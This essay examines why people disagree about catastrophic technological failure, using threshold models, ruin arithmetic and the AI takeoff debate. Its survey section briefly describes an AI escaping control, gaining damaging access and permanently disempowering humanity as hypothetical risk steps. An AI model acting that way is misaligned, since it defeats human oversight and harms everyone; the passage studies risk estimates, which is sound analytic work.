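# Payoff curves and steep walls: why people disagree about whether technologies fail catastrophically

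## What payoff curves and steep walls are

A payoff curve shows how good or bad an outcome is as one variable changes, such as the load on a bridge or the dose of a drug. Some payoff curves slope gently all the way down, while others stay almost level and then drop to nearly nothing over a short stretch. People who agree on most of the facts about a technology can still disagree about whether it will fail catastrophically, perhaps because they have different curves in mind.

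A car's fuel economy on a motorway follows a gentle payoff curve. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of 74 cars and light trucks found the best fuel economy at a steady 40 to 50 miles per hour. Above that, the average vehicle loses 12.4% of its fuel economy between 50 and 60, another 14% between 60 and 70, and another 15.4% between 70 and 80, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Slow Down to Save Fuel* (2017). The 2022 edition puts the total loss from 60 to 80 at about 27%, which means the car uses about 37% more fuel per mile. The losses grow with speed, but no extra mile per hour wastes much more fuel than the one before it, so a driver who misjudges her speed wastes only a little.

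Think Up's *Bending Failure of an Over-Reinforced Concrete beam*, a teaching video for engineering students, shows a one-metre concrete beam with too much steel along its underside. It carries almost 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes, before the concrete near the top crushes and the beam suddenly loses its strength, with little warning. In a companion video, *Bending Failure of an Under-Reinforced Concrete Beam*, a beam of the same size with the right amount of steel carries only 9 kilonewtons, but it sags and cracks well before it gives way. Designers aim for the weaker beam because people underneath it have time to notice these signs.

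The sudden drop in the strong beam's curve is a steep wall, or steep threshold: a narrow stretch over which most of the value disappears. Its width is how far the variable must move to cross it. If the beam were sound at 19.8 kilonewtons and collapsed at 20.2, the wall would be 0.4 kilonewtons wide. The margin is the distance between a system's operating point and the wall, so a load of 15 kilonewtons leaves this beam a margin of about 5. A catastrophe is an irreversible loss of most of the value. This is close to what traders call a "blowup", which *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), a paper applying ideas from financial risk to cancer treatment, describes as a loss large enough to be irreversible. A gentle curve can also end in catastrophe if the variable moves far enough, but a small mistake will not move it that far.

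### From a curve to a range of outcomes

Usually nobody knows exactly where on the curve a system will sit. Taleb and West therefore insist on separating the uncertain variable, X, from the payoff function, f(x), which converts each value of X into a result. Together, the probabilities of X and the payoff function determine the payoff distribution, which gives the probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

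Suppose the load on a structure is equally likely to be any whole number of kilonewtons from 12 to 21. A structure with a steep wall in its payoff curve is worth 100 points at any load up to 20 and nothing above that. It survives nine of the ten possible loads, so its average is 90 points. A structure with a gentler curve is worth 94.5 points at a load of 12 and loses one point with each additional kilonewton. Its average is also 90, but its owner always keeps at least 85.5 points, while the owner of the first structure has a one in ten chance of losing everything.

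Now suppose the engineer was wrong about the range of loads, and the loads really run from 7 to 26. The gentle structure still averages 90, but its worst result falls to 80.5. The walled structure's chance of collapse triples, from 10% to 30%. Taleb and West make this point about bridges, nuclear plants, aircraft and bank balance sheets. They argue that when a system is made robust up to a certain level of stress and collapses beyond it, it is especially vulnerable to errors about how widely the stress varies.

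A vertical wall also leaves only two possible outcomes, intact or destroyed, however complicated the spread of loads. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calls a random variable with two possible values a binary payoff. A load of 200 kilonewtons does the owner no more harm than a load of 21, because either load destroys the beam. The size of the loss is therefore fixed in advance, and only the probability of being past the wall is uncertain.

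### How often, how steep and how near

Arguments about walls often confuse three questions: how often payoff curves contain a wall (frequency), how narrow those walls are (steepness), and where a particular system stands relative to its own wall (position). Answering one can leave the others unanswered. For example, someone who points out that bridges collapse suddenly is describing steepness, which doesn't tell us whether a particular bridge is near collapse. If someone else replies that most bridges never collapse, the reason may be wide margins rather than gentle curves.

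Think Up's two beams show that a steeper wall can also be much farther away. The beam that fails more abruptly also carries twice the load. Under a load of 5 kilonewtons, it has a margin of about 15, against 4 for the beam that fails gradually, so someone certain of that load would be safer under the brittle beam.

In practice the questions are not wholly independent, as Katz (2014) explains in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*. Designers are under pressure to save material and money, which usually means trimming the margin. A heavily optimised design therefore tends to sit close to a cliff (his word for a wall), where its behaviour is also hardest to predict. Katz illustrates this with a simple computer model of a spark in a flammable gas. The burning gas heats itself and burns faster, while diffusion spreads the heat and thins out the fuel. Nearly all the gas burns if the starting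 temperature is above a certain threshold, but below it diffusion outweighs the self-heating and almost none does. The final energy also depends on five other quantities in the model, such as the rate of diffusion, and is most sensitive to all five at the starting temperature where the cliff lies.

Katz then set the temperature slightly above the steepest point, where the plain model burned 71% of the fuel, and added tiny random disturbances that grew with time. The fraction burned varied widely from run to run, and when the disturbances grew fast, most runs hardly burned at all. He thinks it plausible that a system near a cliff is equally sensitive to factors nobody has identified. He is extrapolating from what he calls toy models, but the mechanism is general. A small disturbance determines which of two competing runaway processes wins.

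### What a wall is steep compared with

Whether a wall is steep depends on what its width is compared with. One kilonewton is the same width as a thousand newtons, and neither number is large or small in itself. Three comparisons matter in practice.

One comparison is between the wall's width and the uncertainty about position. An engineer who can measure a load to within a tenth of a kilonewton can treat a wall one kilonewton wide as a slope, and can tell whether she is a third of the way down it. If she can only guess the load to within five kilonewtons, she can't use the details of the slope and can only consider the odds of being on one side or the other. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) work through this situation in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*. This study, by the JASON group of scientific advisers to the US government, is about how to vouch for nuclear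 weapons that the United States no longer tests. Its everyday example is the spark in a petrol engine. The spark needs enough energy to light the fuel, but once the fuel is burning, the energy it releases hardly depends on the spark. The study calls such a process a gate.

Reliability at a gate depends on the margin divided by the uncertainty. Suppose the usual spark energy lies three standard deviations above the threshold. If the energies follow a bell curve, the engine fires more than 99.8% of the time. Eardley and colleagues express this as a ratio above two, because they subtract one unit of uncertainty before measuring the margin. They warn that the ratio must be much larger if the distribution has long tails. In their example, the Lorentzian distribution, a threshold three half-widths away would leave roughly one failure in ten. Nuclear engineers build similar caution into their safety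 cases. They commonly measure the margin from a high estimate of the load, an upper bound at 95% probability and 95% confidence, rather than from their best guess (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026).

The location of the wall may also be uncertain. Brittle materials break at widely varying loads, and Katz estimates that establishing a 95% range for such a system takes perhaps 50 to 100 tests, which nobody can run on a dam or a reactor.

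The width of a wall can also be compared with the size of the next step. Katz notes that a workshop can pull an ingot of soft metal into fine wire, even though the wire's length changes very rapidly with the force, because the operator adjusts the force as the metal stretches. Each adjustment is small compared with the width of the dangerous range, so the operator gets a reading after each one before making the next. Somebody who loads a beam in steps of five kilonewtons crosses a wall half a kilonewton wide in a single step and gets no reading from inside it.

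The last comparison is with the time people need to react. A smooth slope can still carry people down faster than they can respond. Alexander (2023) observes in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, with each point barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, and that nobody should want to ski down it. The same wall can be gradual by one comparison and steep by another. Suppose the load on a beam rises by a hundredth of a kilonewton a day across a wall one kilonewton wide. The steps are tiny, and the crossing takes a hundred days. That is ample warning if an inspector comes every week, but if the inspector comes once a year, the wall is effectively vertical.

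### Jumps and steep slopes

Mathematicians make a more precise distinction, between a curve that jumps and one that is only very steep. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, a post about disagreements in AI safety, opens with a drawing of each. The Heaviside step function takes one value up to a certain point and another after it, with nothing in between. The other curve is a continuous cliff that looks just like the step from far away. Kulveit considers them fundamentally different because the continuous cliff always has intermediate states that somebody might observe and learn from.

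A standard formula for the continuous kind is the logistic curve,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − c)/s)),

where c is the point at which half the value has gone and s controls the sharpness. The fall from 90% of the value to 10% takes up a width of about 4.4 times s. As s shrinks the curve closes in on the step function, but for any s above zero there is some x at which exactly half the value remains.

Taleb and West find the same change from slope to step in finance. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a share price ends up above a set level, and nothing otherwise. Months before the deadline, the option's value rises smoothly with the share price, since the price may still move either way. As the deadline nears, the curve steepens into a step. A smooth curve of *expected* value can therefore hide a vertical wall, if it is smooth only because we don't know which side of the wall we will land on.

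Continuity alone does not rule out a steep wall, because a continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Continuity Assumptions* suggested a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits the slope. If a change in x can alter the payoff by at most L times that change, then losing 80% of the value requires x to move by at least 0.8/L. This is the wall's minimum width, which can be compared with the yardsticks above. The continuity assumption, the prior belief that important variables pass through intermediate stages and do not jump, is useful in practice only with some idea of L.

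Whether a curve jumps also depends on what is on the horizontal axis. Katz's second model, a copper rod under tension, makes this unusually clear. Write ε for the fraction by which the rod has stretched and f for the pull on it, in units of the pull at which it first begins to stretch permanently. With measured values for copper the two obey

f = 1/(1 + ε) + 4ε / ((1 + ε)(0.14 + ε)).

The graph of this equation is a smooth hump when stretch is on the horizontal axis. The force rises, levels off at 2.859 when the rod is about 26% longer, and then falls. If force is on the horizontal axis instead, the curve bends upwards, becomes vertical at 2.859 and stops. The rod breaks under any greater pull because no amount of stretching can balance it. This second curve is the relevant one for someone who hangs weights on the rod, because they are choosing the force.

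Time can produce the same effect. A ball released on a mountain ridge rolls smoothly, but the valley it ends up in switches as the release point crosses the crest. One commenter on Kulveit's post makes the general point that a continuous process can have a long-run outcome that jumps as some parameter varies. Another notes that a quantity can jump when plotted against one variable while changing smoothly along another that nobody plotted. It is therefore easier to find a smooth curve after the event than to know beforehand which curve to watch.

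In measured data, "discontinuity" can also mean a leap far beyond the earlier trend. Such a leap does not prove that the underlying curve jumps, because a steep but continuous slope between two widely spaced measurements would look the same.

### The thesis and where it came from

The thesis is that people who agree on most of the facts about a technology disagree about whether it will fail catastrophically because they start with different beliefs about how common steep walls are, how narrow they are, and how close the nearest one is. It grew out of a long argument about whether advanced AI would arrive abruptly or gradually. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, and according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side. Christiano (2018), in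 *Takeoff speeds*, argued that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed that essay in 2021 without settling much, and Kulveit took this as a sign that they disagreed about something deeper than the facts. He wrote that intuitions about continuity are among the "few top principal components underlying all disagreements about AI safety". He presented this as a view he had formed over the years, without survey evidence, and guessed that the intuitions owe more to how people do mathematics than to specific observations about the world. The thesis extends his idea to technology in general, which he did not do.

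## How the assumed shape changes the estimated chance of catastrophe

A small model shows how beliefs about steepness and position combine. Let m be the margin, positive on the safe side of the wall and negative beyond it, and let the share of value lost be

loss = Φ(−m/s).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from the centre. At m = 0, half the value is lost, whatever s is. The number s sets the width of the wall, and the value falls from 90% to 10% over a distance of about 2.6 times s.

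Two observers, A and B, agree about s but not about the margin. A's best guess is +1 and B's is −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the wall is almost vertical, A puts the chance of total loss at 2.3%, because the true margin would have to be at least two standard deviations below A's guess. By the same reasoning, B puts the chance at 97.7%.

If s is 2 instead, the drop from 90% to 10% takes about five units. Someone whose best guess is μ, with standard deviation σ, expects to lose Φ(−μ/√(s² + σ²)) of the value, or about 31% for A and 69% for B. B's expected loss is now about twice A's, down from more than forty times, and neither thinks a near-total loss is at all likely.

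| Width s | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | A's chance of losing over 90% | B's chance of losing over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 0.05% | 76% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 81.4% | below 0.001% | 29% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 68.6% | below 0.001% | 0.09% |

As the wall gets steeper, expected loss falls for an observer like A, who is fairly sure of being on the safe side, because a steep wall causes no loss until it is reached. A belief in steep walls therefore does not by itself imply that catastrophe is likely, but it does magnify disagreements about position. If the two observers' best guesses of the margin were only +0.25 and −0.25, they would put the expected loss at 45% and 55% on the wide slope, but at 31% and 69% with a vertical wall. If each could also measure the margin to within 0.1, their estimates with the vertical wall would be 0.6%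 and 99.4%.

That last step requires confidence about position as well as a steep wall. The formula treats s and σ in the same way, so large uncertainty about position smooths the expected loss as much as a wide slope would. If A and B return to their original guesses but with a standard deviation of 3, a vertical wall gives expected losses of 37% and 63%, compared with 39% and 61% for the wide slope. People that unsure of their position have little reason to argue about steepness, at least if they care about expected loss.

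The chance of catastrophe also depends on how large a loss counts as one. If the threshold is half the value, the width doesn't matter, because the loss passes one half exactly when m falls below zero. A then says 2.3% and B says 97.7% on every row of the table. If the threshold is 90%, B's answer ranges from 97.7% down to 0.09%, depending on the width. Two people who share B's beliefs can therefore give very different risks because one of them requires a larger loss before calling it a catastrophe.

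### Many chances to cross

A and B considered a single throw, but a technology usually advances through many steps, such as new designs or larger plants, and any of them might cross an unseen wall. If each step has a chance p of crossing one, the chance of at least one crossing in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 steps, a chance of 0.1% per step gives about 5% in total, 1% gives 39%, and 5% gives 92%. People holding any of these three estimates would call the next step "probably fine", but someone who assumes 0.1% would be mildly concerned about the whole sequence, while someone who assumes 5% would be nearly sure it ends badly.

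A run of safe steps is weak evidence about p, the chance of catastrophe at each step. If p is 0.1%, 50 safe steps in a row happen 95% of the time, and if p is 1%, they still happen 61% of the time. The choice of p therefore has to rely on base rates from other technologies.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) extend this arithmetic to unlimited repetition. They call an unrecoverable loss "ruin", like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't keep playing. Someone who keeps accepting a tiny chance of ruin is certain to be ruined eventually. They therefore conclude that any genuine risk of total ruin should be treated as inevitable. The theorem is sound, but ruin can take a long time. At their figure of one in ten thousand per exposure, the total risk is 0.5% after 50 exposures and reaches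 50% after about 6,900.

The calculation is usually said to assume independent steps. What it strictly needs is that the chance of crossing at each step, given that all the earlier steps were safe, stays the same. There are several ways for that to fail:

- People may learn. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with every step, the total never reaches 2%, however many steps follow.
- The system may wear out, or the steps may get bolder. A chance that starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth each time adds up to about 70% over 50 steps, instead of 5%.
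- The steps may all test the same thing. A beam that held a load yesterday will probably hold it today, so 50 repeats may carry hardly more risk than the first.
- Nobody may know p. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% throughout. The total is then about 49%, whereas someone who simply used the average, 2.55%, would get 73%.

In the last case survival is informative, because 50 safe steps reduce the probability that p is the higher figure from 50% to about 7%. Taleb and colleagues compare reasoning from past survival to praising Russian roulette because the last pull did no harm, and they say that only a very large sample can show that a small risk is absent. Both points hold, since 50 safe steps are decent evidence against a 5% chance per step but almost no evidence against a 0.1% chance.

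If each step, taken alone, has a 1% chance of crossing a wall and nothing else is known, the total chance over 50 steps could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if a single hidden condition decides the outcome of every step, and 50% if no two steps would ever fail together. The simple formula's estimate of 39% is towards the top of that range. It's a reasonable default for steps that differ from one another, but too high for steps that share most of their risk.

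### The logistic success curve

Beliefs about position on the curve also affect how much extra effort seems to be worth. Yudkowsky's name for the pattern comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to advise a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods on their own. The man in charge has hardly considered how people might trick the drones. Amber thinks Coral's advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%.

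The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a logistic curve each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, so that

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × effort,

where p is now the chance of success and a and b are constants. Doubling the odds takes 1% to 2%, 50% to 67%, and 99% to 99.5%. The same effort buys one percentage point in the first case and seventeen in the second. Coral does think that a project with a 15% chance might be worth pushing to 30% or 80%. Those two improvements are less alike than they sound, since the first multiplies the odds by 2.4 and the second by almost 23.

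Two people can therefore agree exactly on how much a safety measure changes the odds and still disagree about whether to use it. Someone who thinks the chance of success is near 50% will welcome almost any improvement, but someone who thinks it is one in a million will want a different project.

It is reasonable to expect an S-shaped curve of this general kind, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and so can't keep rising by a constant number of percentage points. A wall combined with uncertainty about position also produces an S. If the wall is vertical, an observer's estimate of the chance of survival is Φ(μ/σ), which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the best guess μ moves from far beyond the wall to well inside it.

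Coral's own reason is that security requires every exposed part of a system to be sound. Suppose a system has 1,000 such parts that fail independently. If each part is 99% reliable, the chance that the whole system holds is 0.004%. At 99.9% it is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. The same proportional cut in the parts' failure rate can therefore have almost no visible effect early on and a large effect later.

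None of this shows that the curve has to be logistic. In the example with 1,000 parts, the first tenfold cut in defects multiplies the odds of success by about 13,000 and the second by about 16, whereas on a logistic curve both factors would be the same. Bell, logistic and Lorentzian curves look similar near the middle, but they differ most far from the wall, which is where Coral places the drone company. If the best guess is five units of spread on the wrong side of a vertical wall, the chance of success is 1 in 3.5 million for a bell curve with the standard deviation as the unit, about 1 in 150 for a logistic distribution with a scale of one, and 1 in 16 for the long-tailed Lorentzian distribution with the half-width as the unit.

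MIRI's dialogue includes no data on real projects, and Coral claims only that success probabilities "often" follow a logistic curve. The million-to-one odds are for an invented company. The dialogue makes a good case for thinking in odds when a project is far from success, but it can't show that any real project is that far from success.

### Heavy tails and ruin

The Lorentzian example shows how much can depend on the tail of a distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme values. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the total. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

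P(loss > x) = x^(−α),

with x measured in units of the smallest loss anyone counts. A lower α means a heavier tail. Take α = 1.5 and a smallest loss of £1 million. The average loss is £3 million, but one in 1,000 exceeds £100 million and one in a million exceeds £10 billion. The costliest 1% of events account for about 22% of all the money lost. If the losses had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the costliest 1% would account for under 6%, and nobody would ever see a loss of £100 million.

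With α = 1.1, the costliest 1% of events account for about two-thirds of total losses. At α = 1, the expected loss is infinite, because losses between £10 million and £100 million contribute as much to it as losses between £1 million and £10 million, and so does every tenfold band above them. The average of past losses from such a distribution will repeatedly look settled until the next very large event raises it. Only data can show whether a particular set of losses, such as those from nuclear accidents, has a tail this heavy.

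Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined. They trace heavy tails to interdependence. Many small, independent shocks largely cancel, so their total roughly follows a bell curve, but when the parts of a system depend on each other, one failure can set off the next. Their example is the crash of 2008. Banks had become more closely tied together during the long calm before it, so anyone who judged the risk by that calm was misled.

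A steep wall by itself fixes the size of the loss. Heavy-tailed losses can arise without a wall, when a gentle curve meets stresses that are occasionally enormous. Combining a wall with heavy-tailed stresses matters because the heavy tail makes safety margins less effective. If stresses follow a bell curve, moving a wall from three standard deviations above the average to six makes a crossing more than a million times rarer. If they follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, doubling the stress a structure can bear makes a crossing only 2.8 times rarer.

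Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty raises the chance of ruin. Doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, but the extra good outcomes can't compensate for the extra bad ones because ruin is irreversible. They conclude that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, since a less reliable model leaves a greater chance of the worst outcomes.

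Observer A is an example of this. If the standard deviation of A's guess rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of being past a vertical wall goes from 2.3% to 16%, and at 2 it reaches 31%. But for B the same change lowers the chance, from 97.7% to 84% and then to 69%. Wider uncertainty moves both estimates towards 50%. The argument therefore holds for people whose best guess puts them on the safe side, which is probably the usual situation for a system that is still standing. It also assumes that people are unsure only about where the wall is. If A decides there is a 50% chance that no wall exists, A's estimate falls by half.

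How much the extra uncertainty matters again depends on the tail. If the best guess is ten units inside a vertical wall, doubling the spread of a bell curve raises the chance of ruin by a factor of about 10¹⁶, but only to one in 3.5 million. Doubling the spread of a Lorentzian raises the chance from 3.2% to 6.3%, and this is the increase worth worrying about. Taleb and colleagues make the same comparison with a thin-tailed risk that rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰.

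Their policy conclusion also depends on treating the harm from ruin as infinite, because ruin lasts for ever. Any probability above zero times an infinite harm is infinite, so weighing harms against benefits becomes pointless. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, and it could not rank a one in ten chance of ruin below a one in a trillion chance. They avoid this by reserving the rule for harm that can spread through a whole system, and by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero". Those limits are sensible, but the second is inconsistent with infinite harm, which makes every probability above zero matter. Somebody has to judge which small probabilities to ignore and which harms can spread, and the mathematics of ruin doesn't settle whether a particular technology falls under the rule. They judged that genetically modified crops do and small amounts of nuclear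 power do not.

### Very small probabilities in large systems

Others take the opposite view of which small probabilities to ignore, and think observers are far too reluctant to say "almost zero". *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, argues against giving an unprecedented disaster at least a 1% or 5% chance because smaller disasters have happened. Its central claim is that large systems tend to push probabilities towards 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion.

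The essay acknowledges that coins are a trivial case and adds an example from the mathematics of networks. In a network of a million points with links between randomly chosen pairs, there is almost certainly no route along the links that visits every point exactly once if the points average 14 links each, but there almost certainly is one if they average 20. The answer is uncertain in a narrow range between those averages, and this range gets narrower relative to the number of links as the network grows.

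This is a good reason to doubt a floor of 1% under every imaginable disaster. But the network is also an example of a steep wall, and the probability is near 0 or 1 only for someone who knows the number of links. For an observer who knows only that the average is 17, give or take 3, the result for a million points is little help, and the estimate should be well away from 0 and 1. A and B are in this position when the wall is vertical. Their estimates of 2.3% and 97.7% come entirely from doubt about which side of the wall they are on.

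The coin calculation also assumes that the flips are independent. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has rigged the 40 coins to all land the same way, the chance of 40 heads is about 0.5%. That is several billion times the textbook figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong. The essay attributes a similar objection to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that even when the system is large, a person's reasoning about it is a small system and therefore prone to mistakes.

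From the New World argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns. It holds that a well-supported pattern like this should be weighed by the amount of evidence behind it, and that critics should produce contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method before they set it aside. It compares a general appeal to human error to Pascal's wager and considers it better suited to theology. The demand for evidence is fair when a model has passed many tests in the conditions where people now use it, as engineers' models of beams have. A model of something unprecedented has passed no such tests, and the chance that it is wrong may be larger than any probability it produces. The essay does show that an estimate of that chance needs its own justification, whether the estimate is one per cent or one in a billion.

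### One forecast or a spread of forecasts

The same mixture of chance and doubt arises when someone combines many people's estimates of a risk. Bates, a health economist, combined such estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% once someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). Bates got 1.6%, even though most of the people whose opinions went into the estimate were more worried than the fund.

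The analysis uses a chain of six steps adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A catastrophe needs all six to happen, and each estimate supposes that the earlier ones have. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered the survey, and their average estimates were as follows:

- People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it: 97.2%.
- Systems that share human aims are at first much harder to build than attractive ones that don't: 72.8%.
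- Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic: 62.5%. (The question concerned AI that escapes control, so deliberate misuse did not count.)
- The AI gets access to something that lets it do great damage: 85.1%.
- Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 57.0%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 87.2%.

The product is 18.7%. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, so the respondents were fairly consistent.

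Bates objected that multiplying averages hides the spread of opinion, and borrowed a remedy from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times to produce a distribution of risks instead of a single figure. Low answers have a disproportionate effect on the distribution. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%, but replacing one of them with 10% lowers the product to below 1%, and raising another to 100% doesn't bring it back to 5%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000 simulated risks.

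Bates assumes a steep wall, as Yudkowsky does, since one condition for using the method is an enormous gap between one outcome and all the others. A gentler payoff curve therefore doesn't explain the low estimate of catastrophe. The estimate is low largely because the model requires six things to go one way for catastrophe to happen, so doubt about any of them lowers the risk. If survival instead required six things to go right, and people gave the same answers about those, the same procedure would put survival at 1.6% and catastrophe at 98.4%. Several readers complained that the model leaves out other routes to disaster, and Bates accepted that its structure needed a separate study.

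Another problem is that randomly mixing respondents' answers lowers the average risk. If one forecaster gives 20% to each of six steps and another gives 95%, their overall risks are 0.006% and 74%, which average to 37%. If a computer draws each step from either of them at random, the average falls to 3.6%, because most of the simulated forecasts combine optimistic and pessimistic answers in a way that neither person would accept. Real respondents were less extreme, and Bates found only modest correlations between their answers, but those correlations still affected the result. The plain average of the overall risks was about 17% when each respondent's six answers stayed together, and a little under 10% when they were mixed.

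The rest of the fall, from just under 10% to 1.6%, comes from using the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each of the n probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. It gives great weight to very low numbers. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk of some disaster is 1% or 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, but the probability of disaster is the plain average, 25.5%, because about 255 out of 1,000 such cases would end in disaster.

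Bates defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for pooling forecasts, and it has performed well in some large comparisons of pooling methods. Those methods combine several people's judgements of the same question into one good estimate. The simulated risks, however, were meant to describe different worlds we might be living in, so by the laws of probability, the overall risk is their plain average. With independent draws, that average is the product of the plain averages for the six steps, which can be calculated without a simulation. When a reader asked for this product, it came to 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation.

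So the spread of opinion is no reason to bet on 1.6%, but it does affect what to do first, which was Bates's main interest. In the coin example, a fund that could find out whether it faced the 1% risk or the 50% risk would want to do so before spending much on protection, because a budget suited to the average, 25.5%, would be wrong either way.

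## How often steep thresholds occur

Calculating the risk of repeated steps requires an estimate of the chance that each step crosses a wall. The estimate can come from understanding how the particular system works, or from counting how often thresholds have occurred elsewhere. Understanding the system is better when possible, because knowing the mechanism usually also reveals where the wall is.

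### Mechanisms that create thresholds

A chain reaction is the clearest mechanism for a steep threshold. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. If each split causes k more on average, a starting population N₀ becomes N₀kⁿ after n generations. With k at 0.99, 1,000 generations shrink the population to about 0.00004 of its original size. With k at 1.01, they multiply it about 21,000-fold, so a 2% change in k changes the result by a factor of almost 500 million.

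When a process multiplies by a factor of k each generation, it has a threshold at k = 1 that gets narrower as the number of generations grows. Over n generations, k has to rise by about 4.6/n to turn tenfold shrinkage into tenfold growth. That is a rise from 0.79 to 1.26 over ten generations, but only from 0.998 to 1.002 over 1,000. Anyone who knows that a process multiplies this way can predict a threshold without having observed one.

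Predicting the damage takes more, because something eventually stops the growth. An infectious disease also spreads only if each case causes more than one new case, but it runs out of people to infect. In the standard model of an epidemic, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−kz),

where k is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune yet. Below k = 1 the only solution is zero. At 1.01 the share is 2%, at 1.1 it is 18%, and at 2 it is 80%. There is an exact threshold, but the harm climbs away from it along a slope. Going from 10% infected to 90% takes a rise in k from 1.05 to 2.56, which is hardly a steep wall.

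A slender column stays nearly straight as the weight on it grows, then buckles, bowing out and folding, close to a critical load P꜀. For a column whose ends can pivot, P꜀ = π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. Doubling the length therefore cuts the critical load to a quarter. Real columns start with a slight bend, which a load P magnifies by roughly 1/(1 − P/P꜀). The bend doubles at half the critical load and grows tenfold at 90% of it, so an inspector who measures the bend gets some warning.

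Walls also appear when parts share a load. Suppose ten cables hold up 100 tonnes, 10 tonnes each, and each cable snaps if it carries more than 11. If one cable fails, the other nine must carry 11.1 tonnes each, and they all snap. Cables that could bear 12 tonnes would survive the loss of one but not of two. Power lines can fail in the same way when one line goes down and its current overloads its neighbours.

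### The argument over whether thresholds are rare

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who leans towards Christiano's side of the argument with Yudkowsky, agrees that you should expect a discontinuity where you know of a critical threshold, as with nuclear weapons or orbits. But he thinks such thresholds are rare in general. He also makes the narrower claim that when people put a lot of effort into improving a metric, it tends to grow fairly smoothly, provided the effort does too. He reasons that competitors have already taken the easy improvements, so a huge one is unlikely to remain.

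The claim covers only metrics that people are trying to improve. If petroleum displaces another fuel, the amount of petroleum burned may rise sharply, but nobody was trying to maximise that, so how well people can heat their homes is a better test.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, offered nuclear weapons and orbital flight as counterexamples, since both depend on a critical threshold. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 could also deliver a bomb much farther than earlier rockets, and governments were certainly trying to increase that range. Wentworth also predicted a jump in how long scientists can make mice live. He expects all the major diseases of ageing to share a single underlying cause, so fixing it would fix them all.

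Shah doubted that one remedy would be enough, given how complicated biology is. He expected several partial remedies, discovered at different times, to produce a smoother graph. He also pointed out that very little effort seems to go into extending the lives of mice, which would make a jump much less surprising. The two discussed a wager on the question. Shah's point about effort is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any jump can be explained afterwards by a lack of effort unless somebody measures the effort beforehand.

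The Sputnik example depended on the choice of metric. Sputnik's altitude was probably roughly in line with earlier records, and the range of its rocket, the R-7, was only about double that of a Second World War bomber. But the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic rose enormously. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains that this had to happen because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it is going fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees at speed v lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cross the narrowest part of the Atlantic, about 1,600 miles, it needs a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second. Its speed over the ground is then roughly 7,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945.

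Grace adds that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the jump. The case therefore fits Shah's exception for known thresholds, and it also shows that a heavily optimised metric can jump. But a few examples aren't enough to establish whether thresholds are rare.

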